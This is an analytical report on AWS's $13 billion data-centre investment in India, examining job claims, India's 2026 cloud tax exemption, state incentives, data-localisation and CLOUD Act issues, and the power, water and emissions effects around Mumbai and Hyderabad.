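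These studies cannot disprove AWS's figure for India. They measure one county at a time, so they miss jobs at, for example, a cable factory three states away, which a national input-output model would count. India also has more spare workers and lower wages than the United States. But the studies suggest that people near Thane or Bharat Future City should expect a burst of construction work followed by perhaps a few hundred lasting jobs at each large site, unless Indian data centres employ many more people than American ones.

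### The companies that use the computing

Supporters of data centres object that counting the people who work inside one misses its purpose. *Data Centers* argues that the count should include the jobs a centre's computing makes possible elsewhere. In its Spanish study, AWS similarly called the value to customers its key contribution but admitted that "reliable estimates are not yet available".

The benefit to businesses that use AWS could easily exceed the benefit to its supply chain. Public First, a consultancy commissioned by AWS, estimated that AWS's services supported 22,000 jobs among French businesses in 2020, about four times AWS's estimate for its French contractors. AWS also cites research by Harvard and MIT economists, who found that its services cut the cost of starting a business by 15% to 27%. For a commissioned study of AWS in India, the research organisation RTI International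 surveyed 2,209 executives. Its main findings were that cloud technology saves money, brings in revenue and creates jobs.

A survey like this can show that customers value the cloud, but not what they would have done without AWS. Some would have used Microsoft or Google, and others would have bought their own servers. Executives who chose a service may also be inclined to report that it worked. And a company that saves money through AI can spend the savings on hiring, or it can manage with fewer people.

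The larger problem is that most of these benefits come from having cloud computing at all, which Indian companies have had for years. They could rent AWS machines in Mumbai from 2016 and machines abroad before that. The benefits of the extra $13 billion include only what the added capacity changes, such as a hospital being able to use an AI model because its records no longer have to leave India, or a start-up getting its chips this week instead of next month. Records of how long customers in Mumbai and Hyderabad wait for AI servers, before and after AWS expands, would measure those changes better than another estimate of jobs per dollar.

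## What laws and agreements give and require

The tax holiday in India's February 2026 budget is an income-tax exemption for foreign cloud companies that use Indian data centres. Parliament enacted it with effect from 1 April 2026 and relaxed its conditions in August, after the pledge. It lasts until 31 March 2047.

The original clause, which TaxGuru (2026), a tax information site, reprints, covers income a foreign company earns in India "by way of procuring data centre services". The foreign company rents computing from an Indian data centre and resells it, and India doesn't tax its profit. An Indian company must run the data centre, and the foreign company must not own or operate any of its equipment or other resources. The foreign company must also sell to users in India only through an Indian reseller and file whatever information the tax authorities require.

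At first the government also had to approve each foreign company and each data centre by name, and the Indian company had to own the site. The amending law dropped both approvals and let the Indian company lease the site instead. The president signed it on 17 August, according to Outlook Business' *Amendment to Taxation Act, Payment and Settlement Systems Act get President's assent* (2026), and it applies from 1 April. The official reasoning, given in TaxGuru's *FAQs — The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* (2026), is that the information companies file is a sufficient check. Orbitax's *India Introduces Several Amendments to Income-Tax Act to Foster Economic Growth* (2026) confirms that the final Act matches those explanations.

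### The tax risk the exemption removes

Under tax treaties such as the one between India and the United States, India can generally tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed place of business there, called a permanent establishment. Amazon has already fought the Indian tax authorities over its cloud income. In May 2025 the Delhi High Court ruled that the online retailer Snapdeal's payments to AWS's American company were neither royalties nor fees for technical help, which India could have taxed without a permanent establishment. Dubey and Sharma (2025), in *(No) Royalty in the Clouds*, note that the American company had no permanent establishment in India.

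That victory may not protect AWS today. According to Verdictum, a legal news site, the case concerned the assessment years 2014–15 and 2016–17, which cover income up to March 2016. AWS opened its Mumbai Region three months later, so the court did not have to decide whether data centres in India give the American company a permanent establishment there.

Earlier rulings gave Amazon reason to worry. *Rewiring digital nexus* (Vasudevan, Bharadwaj and Manaktala, 2026), an article by lawyers that their firm sponsored, describes two. In 2007 a tribunal found that Galileo, a travel booking company, had a permanent establishment because it controlled terminals in Indian travel agents' offices. In 2018 a tax authority reached a similar conclusion about MasterCard's processing equipment, giving more weight to who controlled the machines than to the fact that an Indian subsidiary owned them.

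AWS is already organised much as the exemption requires, with separate Indian companies running the data centres and reselling the services. The August change should also help where the data centre company leases space, as its accounts suggest it does.

The ownership condition could still be a problem. Vasudevan and colleagues point out that the law doesn't define "own" or "operate" for a data centre, and that a foreign company might have proprietary equipment inside one. AWS designs its own chips and runs its cloud as a single worldwide system, so the Indian company would need to own or lease the machines and show that it operates them. Amazon has not said whether it will claim the exemption.

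### What India would tax, in an example

Suppose a foreign cloud company has an Indian subsidiary that spends ₹100 crore a year running a data centre. The subsidiary charges its parent ₹115 crore for the computing. The parent sells ₹120 crore of services to customers abroad and ₹80 crore to its Indian reseller, which charges Indian customers ₹84 crore. The parent's other costs are ₹25 crore, so it makes a profit of ₹60 crore. The table divides that profit in proportion to sales and ignores the reseller's own costs.

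| Profit | Amount (₹ crore) | Does India tax it? |
|---|---|---|
| Indian data centre company | 15 | Yes |
| Indian reseller | 4 | Yes |
| Foreign company, from customers abroad | 36 | No |
| Foreign company, from sales to the Indian reseller | 24 | Unclear, perhaps not |

India would certainly tax ₹19 crore of the ₹79 crore profit, collecting a little under ₹5 crore at a rate of 25%.

The data centre company's 15% margin comes from a safe harbour in the tax rules. Related companies can choose what they charge each other, so a parent could underpay its Indian subsidiary to move profit out of the country. Tax officials normally check such prices against what unrelated companies would have agreed. Under the safe harbour, they accept the price without a detailed check if the subsidiary charges its costs plus 15%.

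The last row of the table matters most for AWS, which seems to be building mainly for Indian customers. The clause does not limit the exemption to services delivered outside India, though Bloomberg Law's *India Unveils 20-Year Tax Break to Woo Global Data Centers* (2026) reported that it did. It requires the foreign company to use an Indian reseller, and does not say that the company's income from that reseller is taxable. Vasudevan and colleagues think a company selling computing or storage can argue that the exemption covers all its income from those services, including what the reseller pays it. They consider the argument weaker for a video service that only stores its films in India, because its subscribers are paying for more than data centre capacity.

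If this reading is right, an Indian bank could pay AWS for computing in Mumbai and most of the profit could leave India untaxed. The share of the profit that stayed in India would depend on the reseller's margin, and the 15% safe harbour covers only the data centre company.

The rule may change little for the data centre company. Its profit in the year to March 2025 was about 10% of its depreciation and running costs, or about 14% before tax if the accounts state profit after tax at 25%. So it may already have been charging its parent on roughly this basis.

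The margin can also be used to roughly estimate the income tax India could collect from the pledge. If Amazon eventually charges the full $13 billion to the data centre company's costs and adds 15%, the company will make a profit of about $2 billion and owe about $500 million in tax at 25%. It would pay this over the life of the buildings and machines, much of it after 2030. The estimate excludes the reseller's tax, employees' taxes and any duties on equipment, and it is slightly too high because companies don't write off the cost of land.

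The August law could also affect how much of Amazon's hardware budget stays in India. It lets foreign companies that lend equipment to Indian contract manufacturers keep an exemption until 2041, and TaxGuru's *Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026 Proposes Key Changes* (2026) shows that the covered products include servers. More local assembly would give Indian suppliers a larger share of each server's price, though the chips would still come from abroad.

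### Land, power and inspections in Telangana

State governments control much of what a data centre needs to open. In Telangana, data centre companies are exempt from statutory power cuts and count as an essential service, according to *Industry outlook, Opportunity in Telangana*, a page from the state's investment agency, Invest Telangana. They can run three shifts a day and employ women at night. They are also exempt from routine inspections under seven labour laws, including those on factories, minimum wages and contract labour. The companies certify their own compliance, and inspectors come only after a specific complaint.

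These terms cost the state little money, but they put some of the burden on other people. If a data centre keeps its power during a shortage, other users have to use less. Underpaid workers have to complain before an inspector will investigate, and contract staff may fear losing their jobs if they do.

AWS also requested more land during the Davos talks in January 2025 (Full Hyderabad, 2025), and the government agreed, according to WebJosh's *Amazon Web Services to invest Rs 60,000 crore in Telangana* (2025). AWS appears to have received the land, since its two sites outside Hyderabad grew from 81 acres in the 2020 approvals to about 300 in the 2026 plans. Neither report gives a price for the extra land, so it is unclear whether the state sold it at a discount.

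Telangana's IT department quotes the state's IT minister, Sridhar Babu, as promising AWS "best incentives and complete support" after an earlier meeting, but doesn't list any incentives. The December 2025 framework agreement is only slightly more specific. Tech Observer reports that it includes help with infrastructure and clearances, as well as "facilitation measures", which could mean anything from administrative help to discounted electricity.

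Telangana's chief minister, Revanth Reddy, has told officials that the state needs a structured policy on data centre incentives, according to Hyderabad News Hunt. This suggests that the state has been settling at least some terms company by company. He also asked officials to be generous to farmers whose land the state acquires, arguing that land is a small part of what data centre companies spend. Land and buildings made up a small share of Amazon's 2020 plan for Hyderabad, which supports his argument.

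### Maharashtra and its rivals

Less is public about what Maharashtra gives AWS. AWS bought its land in Thane from a private developer and paid stamp duty on it, so it seems to have received neither cheap public land nor a full waiver of that tax. It mainly needs building permission and a reliable grid connection from the state there.

Other states have published more generous terms. Gujarat pays data centre developers ₹1 for each unit (kilowatt-hour) of electricity for 20 years, refunds their electricity duty for the same period and waives stamp duty on land, according to India Briefing, a business advisory site. To qualify, developers must get at least 51% of the electricity for their core operations from renewable or other green sources. A data centre drawing a constant 100 megawatts uses 876 million units a year, so the ₹1 subsidy alone would be worth about ₹88 crore a year, or ₹1,750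 crore over 20 years. The International Bar Association's *Green data centres in India* describes electricity duty exemptions in Karnataka and Uttar Pradesh too.

Andhra Pradesh has offered the largest incentives to a single company. Outlook Business' *Andhra Govt Allots 480 Acres for Adani-Google AI Data Centre in Visakhapatnam* (2025) reports that the state will return ₹22,000 crore over time to Raiden Infotech, the company setting up Google's data centres, on an investment of more than ₹87,500 crore. That is about a quarter of the investment. The same share of AWS's ₹60,000 crore plan for Telangana would be ₹15,000 crore, or about $1.6 billion. Nothing public shows that AWS has received such an offer, but it could cite Google's terms in negotiations.

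AWS's existing sites weaken that threat. A third Region in Gujarat would need new land, at least three Availability Zones and new network links. Customers already running systems in Mumbai or Hyderabad would gain little from it. AWS can more easily shift money between its two existing Regions, so Telangana and Maharashtra have less reason to match Gujarat's subsidies than to compete with each other on how quickly they approve buildings and connect them to the grid.

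### No published duty to spend

None of these arrangements appears to oblige Amazon to invest the $13 billion. The income-tax exemption requires no minimum investment, only that a company meet the conditions on ownership, resale and information. Maharashtra's memorandum is a statement of intent. The official account of Telangana's framework agreement describes no penalty if AWS invests less or more slowly than it promised. An unpublished contract could be stricter, particularly about land.

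A 2025 draft of India's national data centre policy, which Business Standard reviewed, would have tied a tax exemption to targets for capacity, energy efficiency and jobs. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade body, opposed that approach. It argued that the exemption should provide tax certainty without being used to impose "wider investment, capacity, or sourcing conditions", according to IANS's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026). The August law mostly follows Nasscom's view, but it lets the tax authorities add conditions for data centres through rules, so the government could still introduce some of the draft's targets.

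Many of the concessions protect the government in another way, because a company benefits only if it builds. A data centre that never opens earns no exempt profit and uses no subsidised electricity. Land is the main exception, because if a state acquires fields for a campus and AWS leaves them empty, the farmers have already lost them. A construction deadline, with a right to take the land back, would probably protect Telangana better than the monthly meetings Reddy has promised to hold with Amazon.

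### Whether the concessions are worth their cost

The government's case for the exemption is that it gives investors certainty. *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026), from the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, argues that data centres need a great deal of money before they earn anything and that countries are competing to attract them. It cites United Nations figures showing that data centres accounted for more than a fifth of the value of the world's new foreign investment projects announced in 2025. It adds that India will still tax the data centre company and the reseller. On this view, India gives up tax on business that might otherwise have gone to another country, but still gets the data centres and a taxable margin on their costs.

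Critics doubt that the business would have gone elsewhere. BasisPoint Insight's *We Don't Need No Data-Centre Coddling* argues that big technology companies had already shown they wanted to build in India, and calls the exemption a break "no foreign hyperscaler is asking for". The Press Information Bureau's own figures support this argument. Two weeks after the budget, it counted nearly $70 billion of data centre investment under way and another $90 billion announced, and companies must have planned nearly all of it before they knew about the exemption.

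Amazon's record fits either account. It announced its $35 billion plan two months before the budget, so the exemption can't have prompted that plan, but it added the $13 billion afterwards. By then, demand and rivals' pledges had also grown, and in June the government still had to approve each company by name before that company could benefit. The exemption may have made the extra investment more attractive without being the reason for it.

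AIFAP's *Tax holidays for foreign data centres is not in public interest* reproduces a letter to the government that contains the critics' largest estimate of the cost, around ₹95,000 crore (about $10 billion) in lost revenue for a single 1,000 MW data centre. Even at a tax rate of 35%, a loss that large implies about ₹2.7 lakh crore of profit over the 21 tax years of the exemption, or ₹13,000 crore a year, which is nearly two-thirds of AWS India's latest annual revenue. A data centre of that size full of AI chips might conceivably earn that much, but the estimate also assumes that India would otherwise have collected the tax. The exemption would cost almost nothing if the courts had decided that using an Indian data centre doesn't by itself give a foreign company a permanent establishment. It could cost a lot if they had followed the MasterCard ruling, though India could have taxed only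 the part of the profit that came from the Indian operations.

IMPRI, an Indian policy institute, published a different objection, written before the August change, that Google would get no exemption for a data centre it wholly owned and that the compulsory reseller would be a "state-fostered freerider" taking a cut for no work. The first claim is too broad. A foreign company can't own the data centre directly, but the safe harbour is specifically for Indian data centre companies related to the foreign one. Amazon owns its reseller, so the cut would stay within the group, although a company without an Indian sales arm would have to set one up or pay somebody else.

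Indian data centre owners such as Adani may also gain. ThePrint argues that they can charge foreign tenants more now that those tenants have long-term certainty about tax. AWS would share less of its benefit with landlords than a company that rents all its sites, because it owns several of its own.

### Which data has to stay in India

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets companies send personal data abroad unless the government restricts transfers to a particular country, but it leaves stricter rules for individual industries in place. The best known is a 2018 order from the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, which requires payment companies to store payment data only in India. A clothing shop can therefore keep its stock records on AWS servers in Oregon, while a payment company has to keep its transaction records in India, such as in Mumbai.

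The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology approves, or "empanels", the cloud providers that government bodies choose from, after auditors check each provider's quality, availability and security. In 2017 AWS became the first global provider to receive full approval, for its Mumbai Region, according to Amazon Web Services' *Accelerating India's digital future*. The ministry later approved the Hyderabad Region too. Approval doesn't oblige any public body to buy from AWS. With two approved Regions, a public body can keep its backup in another city without sending it abroad, and so can some financial institutions supervised by the securities regulator. Systems built on AWS include Co-WIN, which handled more than 2.2 billion Covid vaccinations, and DigiLocker, where people keep official documents.

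Some government data must stay in data centres belonging to the National Informatics Centre (NIC), the government's IT agency, and can't be moved even to an approved Region. In February 2026, four months before the pledge, Amazon (2026) announced that it would work with Yotta, an Indian cloud provider, to put AWS equipment in NIC data centres. The equipment, called Outposts, consists of racks of AWS servers that customers keep on their own premises and use much like an AWS Region. Outposts will be part of MeghRaj 2.0, the new version of the government's cloud.

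NIC's buildings have limited space, so the plan lets a public service's applications expand into an AWS Region in India when many people use the service at once. The AWS Region would handle tasks such as taking in data, which then goes back to NIC within hours. Some data may therefore leave NIC's buildings temporarily, though it stays in the country, and officials will have to decide which kinds of data can leave. The plan could also bring AWS more government business in Mumbai and Hyderabad, but Amazon gives no contract value and doesn't connect the plan with the $13 billion.

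### American demands for data stored in Mumbai

Keeping data in India doesn't by itself prevent American authorities from obtaining it. In 2018 the US Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to hand over emails it stored in Ireland. Congress settled the matter that year by passing the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" even when it is stored abroad. American investigators still need a warrant or another valid legal order.

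That law therefore applies to data in Mumbai if a company subject to it controls the data. An Indian affiliate of Amazon owns and operates the Region, so Amazon could argue that its American parent lacks control, but an American court could find that the parent has control in practice. Under the tax rules, Amazon's American company benefits in India from keeping its distance from the data centres, yet it also has to run a worldwide cloud that includes them. The Indian tax test differs from the American test of control, so a company could pass the Indian one and still have to obey an American warrant.

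AWS responds that the CLOUD Act does not give American officials automatic or unlimited access. The company says it examines each demand, challenges those that are too broad or conflict with local law, and tells customers about them when it legally can. It also recommends encryption. If a ministry encrypts its files before uploading them and keeps the only keys, AWS can hand over only the encrypted files.

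Encryption is the stronger protection, because it doesn't depend on AWS winning in court. But it works best for stored files. A database search or an AI model usually needs readable data, so the data must be decrypted on AWS's machines, at least briefly. AWS says it designed Nitro, the system of chips and software underlying its servers, to prevent its own staff from accessing data at that point. The Yotta arrangement also includes Nitro. A ministry has to trust that design or keep its most sensitive work off AWS.

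### Indian clouds and foreign ones

Supporters of the tax exemption see foreign companies' data centres in India as a way to reduce the country's dependence on others. Open Magazine's *Openomics 2026* (2026) quotes Debasish Mishra of the consulting firm Deloitte as saying that India consumes around 20% of the world's data but hosts only about 3% of its data centre capacity, so infrastructure abroad serves much of its demand. Amazon's pledge would narrow that gap. It would also put a company, its buildings and its machines within reach of Indian courts and regulators, who lack that reach when an Indian customer uses a server in Oregon.

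It wouldn't put an Indian company in charge. BasisPoint Insight argues that India will need its own data centres and even its own chips, and that the government should invest in those with the money it is giving up in tax. That would be hard, because the budget provides ₹1,000 crore, or a little over $100 million, for the new phase of the national semiconductor programme in 2026–27, and AWS alone plans to spend about 40 times as much in India in an average year. BasisPoint Insight also expects most of the new jobs to come from building applications on AI models that other companies have already trained, and those applications could run on AWS as well as on an Indian cloud.

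Yotta's work with AWS shows that the two can sometimes be combined. Yotta sells its own government-approved cloud, which it describes as sovereign, and competes with AWS for some customers. Yet it is helping to bring AWS into NIC's data centres. Sunil Gupta, Yotta's chief executive, says the combination lets departments expand their services and use generative AI while keeping their data in India. NIC gets AWS's databases and other ready-made services without having to develop them, but it may find AWS harder to leave as it builds more on those services.

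An Indian owner wouldn't end the dependence on American technology either. Yotta promotes its AI service partly by citing its close partnership with Nvidia, so it relies on an American company for its most important hardware. Yotta would be less exposed than AWS to an American order for a customer's data, but restrictions on chip exports could hurt both.

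## What measurements show about power, water and air

The servers Amazon installs in Mumbai and Hyderabad will need electricity for cooling as well as computing. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) shows how much extra a data centre uses:

PUE = total electricity the site uses ÷ electricity its computers use

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use, so at a PUE of 1.0 all the electricity would go to the computers. AWS meters the two quantities separately and calculates the ratio every minute, according to its *Power Usage Effectiveness (PUE) Methodology* (2024). The yearly averages AWS publishes for India cover only the data centres it operates itself.

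| Region | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mumbai | 1.44 | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Hyderabad | 1.50 | 1.46 | 1.43 |

In 2025, AWS's power usage effectiveness (PUE) in Mumbai was 1.40, meaning it used 40 units of electricity on cooling and other overheads for every 100 used by its computers. Its worldwide average was 1.14, according to Amazon's *Sustainability Report 2025 AWS Summary*. Both Indian Regions are improving, but at its recent pace Mumbai would reach only 1.30 by 2030, still worse than IDC's estimate of 1.25 for the current public cloud average.

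AWS also says its infrastructure is up to 4.1 times as energy-efficient as companies' own servers, based on a study by Accenture and AWS. Little of that gain can come from cooling in India. IDC puts the average PUE of companies' own data centres at 1.63, so moving a job to Mumbai would save about 14% on overheads. The rest of the gain would have to come from better chips and busier servers. A new AI service that doesn't replace an existing one adds to electricity use even in an efficient building.

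### Cooling without water

India's heat explains part of the gap with the rest of AWS, and the cooling method probably explains much of the remainder. Amazon says its operating data centres in India use air-cooled chillers, which work like large air conditioners and need no cooling water. Elsewhere, AWS cools with outside air where the weather allows and evaporates water on the hottest days. This uses less electricity than running chillers.

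Water usage effectiveness (WUE) measures the other side of this trade:

WUE = litres of water withdrawn ÷ kilowatt-hours the computers use

AWS's worldwide water use in 2025 was 0.12 litres per kilowatt-hour. Amazon's *AWS Cloud* compares this with an industry average of 0.84. Amazon calculated that average itself from a published estimate that data centres consume 0.56 litres, assuming that they flush away a third of the water they withdraw to stop salts building up as the rest evaporates.

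A data centre can save water on site and still cause more water use elsewhere. If AWS ran 100 MW of computers in Mumbai all year, it would need 26 MW more at a PUE of 1.40 than at 1.14, or about 228 million kilowatt-hours a year. Cooling at AWS's worldwide WUE would take about 105 million litres of water a year. An inland coal plant typically evaporates around 2 litres for each kilowatt-hour it generates, so producing the extra electricity there could use four times as much water as the data centre saved. A coastal plant can use seawater instead. The comparison is rough, because evaporative cooling in Mumbai would probably need more water than AWS's average and still not bring the PUE down to 1.14.

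### A million litres a day in Mumbai

AWS left the WUE entries for both Indian Regions blank on its fact sheet and gave no reason there. It most likely considers the measure irrelevant to buildings that use no cooling water. But the fact sheet also lists withdrawals of 383.6 million litres of water in Mumbai and 56.1 million in Hyderabad in 2025.

Amazon's water total for Mumbai comes to about a million litres a day, far more than staff would need for toilets and drinking. Amazon expects its large Thane site to need 10,000 litres a day for staff. Leaked Amazon records obtained by SourceMaterial list 16 data centres in Mumbai, which at Thane's rate would need 160,000 litres a day between them.

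Rented buildings are the most probable explanation. AWS counts cooling water at every data centre it uses, including those run by other companies, according to Amazon's *AWS Customer Water Withdrawals Methodology* (2026). Amazon's statement about water in India claims only that "Amazon-operated data centres" there use no water for cooling. If its landlords in Mumbai cool with water, that statement and the million litres a day can both be true. Amazon's broader claim, that it uses no cooling water in "any of our data centers in India", would then be true only if "our" excludes rented space.

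Hyderabad fits this explanation. AWS has built its own data centres there and withdrew about 154,000 litres of water a day. That is not much more than the 125,000 litres a day it plans to use at Thane, mostly for landscaping.

The leaked electricity figure for 2023 gives a rough WUE for Mumbai. At that year's PUE, Amazon's computers there would have used about 434 million kilowatt-hours. Dividing the 2025 water withdrawals by that gives 0.88 litres per kilowatt-hour, close to the industry average. Electricity use has certainly grown since 2023, so the true figure for 2025 must be lower. But electricity use would have had to grow more than sevenfold in two years to bring Mumbai down to AWS's worldwide figure of 0.12.

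An independent auditor checks AWS's water data for each site, but AWS publishes only the total for each city. Some Indian operators disclose less, or less reliably. Down To Earth's *India's digital thirst* reports that Sify Technologies, which runs 14 data centres, reported withdrawing 6.1 billion litres in one year and 307 million the next, a fall of 95%. Independent comparisons have the same weakness when they use companies' own averages. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* uses such averages for the 20 largest operators.

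National estimates are even harder to use. Systemiq's *Scaling India's Data Centre Ecosystem* (2026) puts Indian data centres' water use in 2024 at about 150 billion litres, which would make AWS's share 0.3%. But *Mumbai's Data Center Dreams Run on Coal and Inequality* (Sushmita, 2025) cites an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that these data centres used 6 to 9 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023. Together, the estimates imply at least 17 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, about 20 times the industry average Amazon uses. The water estimate either includes water used at power plants or is much too high.

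Local shortages are a better guide to the harm a data centre might do. Sharma and Desai (2025), in *Can India's water-stressed cities sustain AI data centers?*, report growing water shortages in Navi Mumbai, where AWS plans its Taloja site, and link them to data centres that cool with drinking water. AWS can't be a main cause of shortages across greater Mumbai, because its withdrawals equal about 0.1% of what two of the city's reservoirs supply. A large new data centre could still worsen shortages in a district where taps already run dry, unless it cools with air or recycled sewage.

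Amazon plans to use recycled sewage to cool some of its newest data centres in Mumbai and Hyderabad, where it says most sewage goes unused. Its plans for Thane are less clear. Amazon says the site's closed-loop cooling will consume no water, and that the site will use 125,000 litres a day, including 115,000 litres of treated sewage for landscaping. Activists point out that the city has agreed to supply 12 million litres of recycled sewage a day, according to The Free Press Journal's *Amazon Defends Balkum Hyperscale Data Centre As Thanekars Demand Its Relocation*.

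Over a year, that would be 4.4 billion litres, nearly half of what AWS withdrew worldwide in 2025. AWS seems unlikely to need that much in Thane, but an air-cooled site would need almost none. Amazon says it bases its water permit applications on early designs, which it later improves. If it did switch to recycled sewage, the site would use less electricity than with air cooling, without taking drinking water from residents. That might well be better for the city, though it isn't what Amazon has told residents.

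### What the water projects offset

On 19 June 2026, six days before the pledge, Amazon announced that it had become "water positive" in India a year early. Reuters reported in *Amazon points to water conservation steps in India amid data centre scrutiny* (2026) that technology companies were under growing pressure over the resources their AI data centres use. Amazon says it returned 120% of the water its Indian operations used in 2025. That figure covers offices and warehouses as well as data centres, so it doesn't show how much AWS alone returned there. Worldwide, AWS returned 75% of the water it used.

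AWS's *Water Positive Methodology* gives the formula AWS uses for its data centres:

Water positive % = (reused water + water from replenishment projects) ÷ (total withdrawal − water from sustainable sources)

Treated sewage presumably counts as a sustainable source. If so, AWS would subtract 115,000 of Thane's 125,000 litres a day and have 10,000 left to offset.

By volume, the Indian projects exceed AWS's withdrawals. Amazon worked with SEARCH, a local charity, to restore ten ponds and dig 100 more in 12 villages near its Hyderabad data centres. The ponds provide nearly 86 million litres a year, about one and a half times AWS's withdrawals in the city, and help to refill depleted groundwater. A larger project in the Vaitarna basin, north of Mumbai, should replenish 1.3 billion litres a year when it is finished in 2027, more than three times what AWS withdrew in Mumbai in 2025.

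These projects don't necessarily help the people who share a water supply with a data centre. The Vaitarna project recharges groundwater for farming, and Amazon quotes a partner's estimate that 700 families will earn about 80% more from better winter harvests. That benefits farmers, but it won't supply homes in Navi Mumbai in May. AWS also counts projects with WaterAid and Water.org that supply households with safe water. These can matter more to a family than a recharged aquifer, but they don't add water to the river basin. The accounting also leaves out the water that power plants use, even though air cooling shifts some of the demand to them.

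### Heat and diesel fumes in Thane

Air-cooled chillers release the servers' heat outdoors, and Thane residents fear this will make their neighbourhood hotter. Amazon says the heat will disperse without affecting the air temperature nearby, but it cites no measurements or modelling in its statement. The activists who predict a permanent "urban heat island" don't offer measurements either. The effect will depend on how much electricity the site uses, how high the chillers stand and which way the wind blows, so a study of another data centre wouldn't be enough to predict it.

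Residents also object to the nearly 190 diesel generators planned for the site. Amazon says these will mostly run for brief tests in the middle of the day. Their number alone is a poor measure of pollution, which also depends on their emission controls and on how often the power fails. AWS says it voluntarily fits equipment that cuts nitrogen oxides, particles and carbon monoxide below required levels. It has started using renewable diesel in backup generators, but only in parts of Europe and the United States.

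SourceMaterial found documents showing that the colocation data centres where Amazon rents space in Mumbai had bought 41 diesel generators for backup power and were seeking approval for more. It also cites a 2025 report by the Center for Study of Science, Technology and Policy, an Indian research group, which identified diesel generators in general as a major source of air pollution in the region. Neither finding shows how much pollution Amazon's generators produce. Estimating that would require records of their running hours and fuel use.

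### If AWS adds 100 megawatts

Amazon has not tied the $13 billion to an amount of computing capacity, so this estimate uses 100 MW as an illustration. At Mumbai's PUE of 1.4, a data center with 100 MW of computers would draw 140 MW. Running at full load all year, it would use about 1.23 terawatt-hours. India's grid has recently emitted a little over 0.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour on average, so generating that electricity would emit nearly 900,000 tonnes a year, before counting any renewable energy Amazon buys. Emissions would be lower at a more typical load.

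Amazon's $13 billion pledge would buy several hundred megawatts of data center capacity, even after running costs, if each megawatt cost as much as in Google's Visakhapatnam plan. Expensive AI chips would reduce that figure.

Jefferies estimates that Indian data centres used 6 to 9 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023. One 100 MW expansion would have added between a seventh and a fifth to that total. Systemiq puts data centres' share of India's electricity at only about 0.5% in 2024 and reports a projection that their consumption will more than double by 2030. Jefferies expects capacity to grow twelvefold to 17,000 MW by then, more than twice what Savills expects. Jefferies' forecast looks too high, given how little capacity is under construction.

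Local effects can be large even if the national share stays small. Ankit Saraiya, who runs the power equipment supplier Techno & Electric Engineering, told SourceMaterial that data centres will use a third of Mumbai's energy by 2030. His company would benefit from that growth. Mumbai's demand peaked at close to 4,500 MW in 2025, so a single site drawing 140 MW would add about 3% to that peak.

Amazon says its data centres draw power from its own high-voltage substations wherever possible, rather than from the local network that supplies homes. This should keep them from overloading a neighbourhood's cables and transformers, but they still rely on the same power plants and long-distance lines as the homes.

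### Matching by the year and by the hour

Amazon says it matched all the electricity it used worldwide in 2025 with renewable energy, for the third year running. Amazon's *Renewable Energy Methodology* (2025) explains the calculation:

Renewable share = (energy from projects Amazon supports + renewable energy already in local grids) ÷ electricity Amazon uses

Amazon totals each part worldwide over a calendar year, and an outside firm checks the result. Amazon tries to buy renewable energy on the grids where it uses electricity but may buy it elsewhere. It also counts wind, solar and hydropower that would have been on the grid without Amazon.

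A data centre can match its yearly electricity use with renewable energy and still run on coal at some hours. Suppose the 140 MW site runs at full load and Amazon contracts for a solar farm that produces the same amount of energy, all of it in ten hours of daylight. On an average day, the site uses and the farm produces 3,360 megawatt-hours, so the match is 100%. But the site uses only 1,400 megawatt-hours while the sun is up. It takes the other 1,960 from the grid over the remaining 14 hours, so solar power covers 42% of its use when matched hour by hour.

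Other customers use the surplus solar power in the daytime, so some coal plants can burn less. If electricity caused the same emissions by day and by night, the farm would cancel most of the site's emissions. It cancels less as India builds more solar farms, because an additional farm then displaces less coal at noon and generates nothing at night. Wind and batteries help more because they can supply power at night. Amazon's three recently announced Indian projects are all wind farms, in Karnataka, Maharashtra and Tamil Nadu, with a combined capacity of 379 MW. In much of India, though, wind is strongest during the monsoon and weaker for much of the rest of the year.

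In October 2023, Amazon attributed all the electricity its Mumbai and Hyderabad Regions had used in 2022 to renewable energy, although its first utility-scale solar farm in India had not started operating. The claim must have relied on other sources, such as renewable power already on the grid or certificates, which let a buyer claim renewable energy that someone else generates. Amazon's method lets it buy extra certificates while it waits for contracted projects, which take two to three years to build.

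Amazon says it fully matched 25 of its cloud Regions in 2025 but doesn't name them alongside that claim. The worldwide figure could be 100% even if Mumbai and Hyderabad were well below that.

Amazon's long contracts help developers borrow money to build new projects, which buying certificates from old wind farms does not. Amazon has backed 53 wind and solar projects in India, which it says can generate more than 4 million megawatt-hours a year, over six times what its Mumbai data centres used in 2023. In its statement on Thane, Amazon says the projects already generate this much, but its spokeswoman told SourceMaterial that they would do so "once operational". At least one project may also have shrunk, since Amazon described its Osmanabad wind farm in Maharashtra as 198 MW in 2023 and now lists it as 98 MW.

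AWS could outgrow this supply quickly. At full capacity, the four data centres it proposes at Taloja would use just over 4 million megawatt-hours a year. To keep its claim true for India without relying on the existing grid or on projects abroad, Amazon will need to contract for new wind and solar farms about as fast as it fills new data centres.

### Why the Trombay coal plant stayed open

A wind farm elsewhere in Maharashtra can replace a coal plant in Mumbai only if power lines can carry its electricity into the city. Mumbai generates roughly 1,800 MW locally, according to the energy analyst Ashok Pendse, and imports the rest. When the lines into Mumbai are full, the city has to run local plants even if cheaper or cleaner power is available outside.

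One of these is Tata Power's plant at Trombay, in the Mahul district. In an investigation published in November 2025 alongside reporting by the Guardian, SourceMaterial called data centres the biggest single factor in Mumbai's failure to end its dependence on fossil fuels. Tata's coal plant and Adani's at Dahanu, about 100 km from the city, had been due to close in 2024, but the authorities reversed that decision in late 2023.

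SourceMaterial relies on leaked Amazon records for the company's data centres and electricity use, and on the two power companies' own arguments for the coal plants. MERC's *Order in Case No 39 of 2023* (2023), from Maharashtra's electricity regulator, records that Tata's distribution business listed 200 MW of data centre projects among its major new loads. Sushmita reports that Adani's distributor expected demand to rise from about 50 MW to 638 MW by 2027, with data centres accounting for 354 MW, or about 60%, of the increase.

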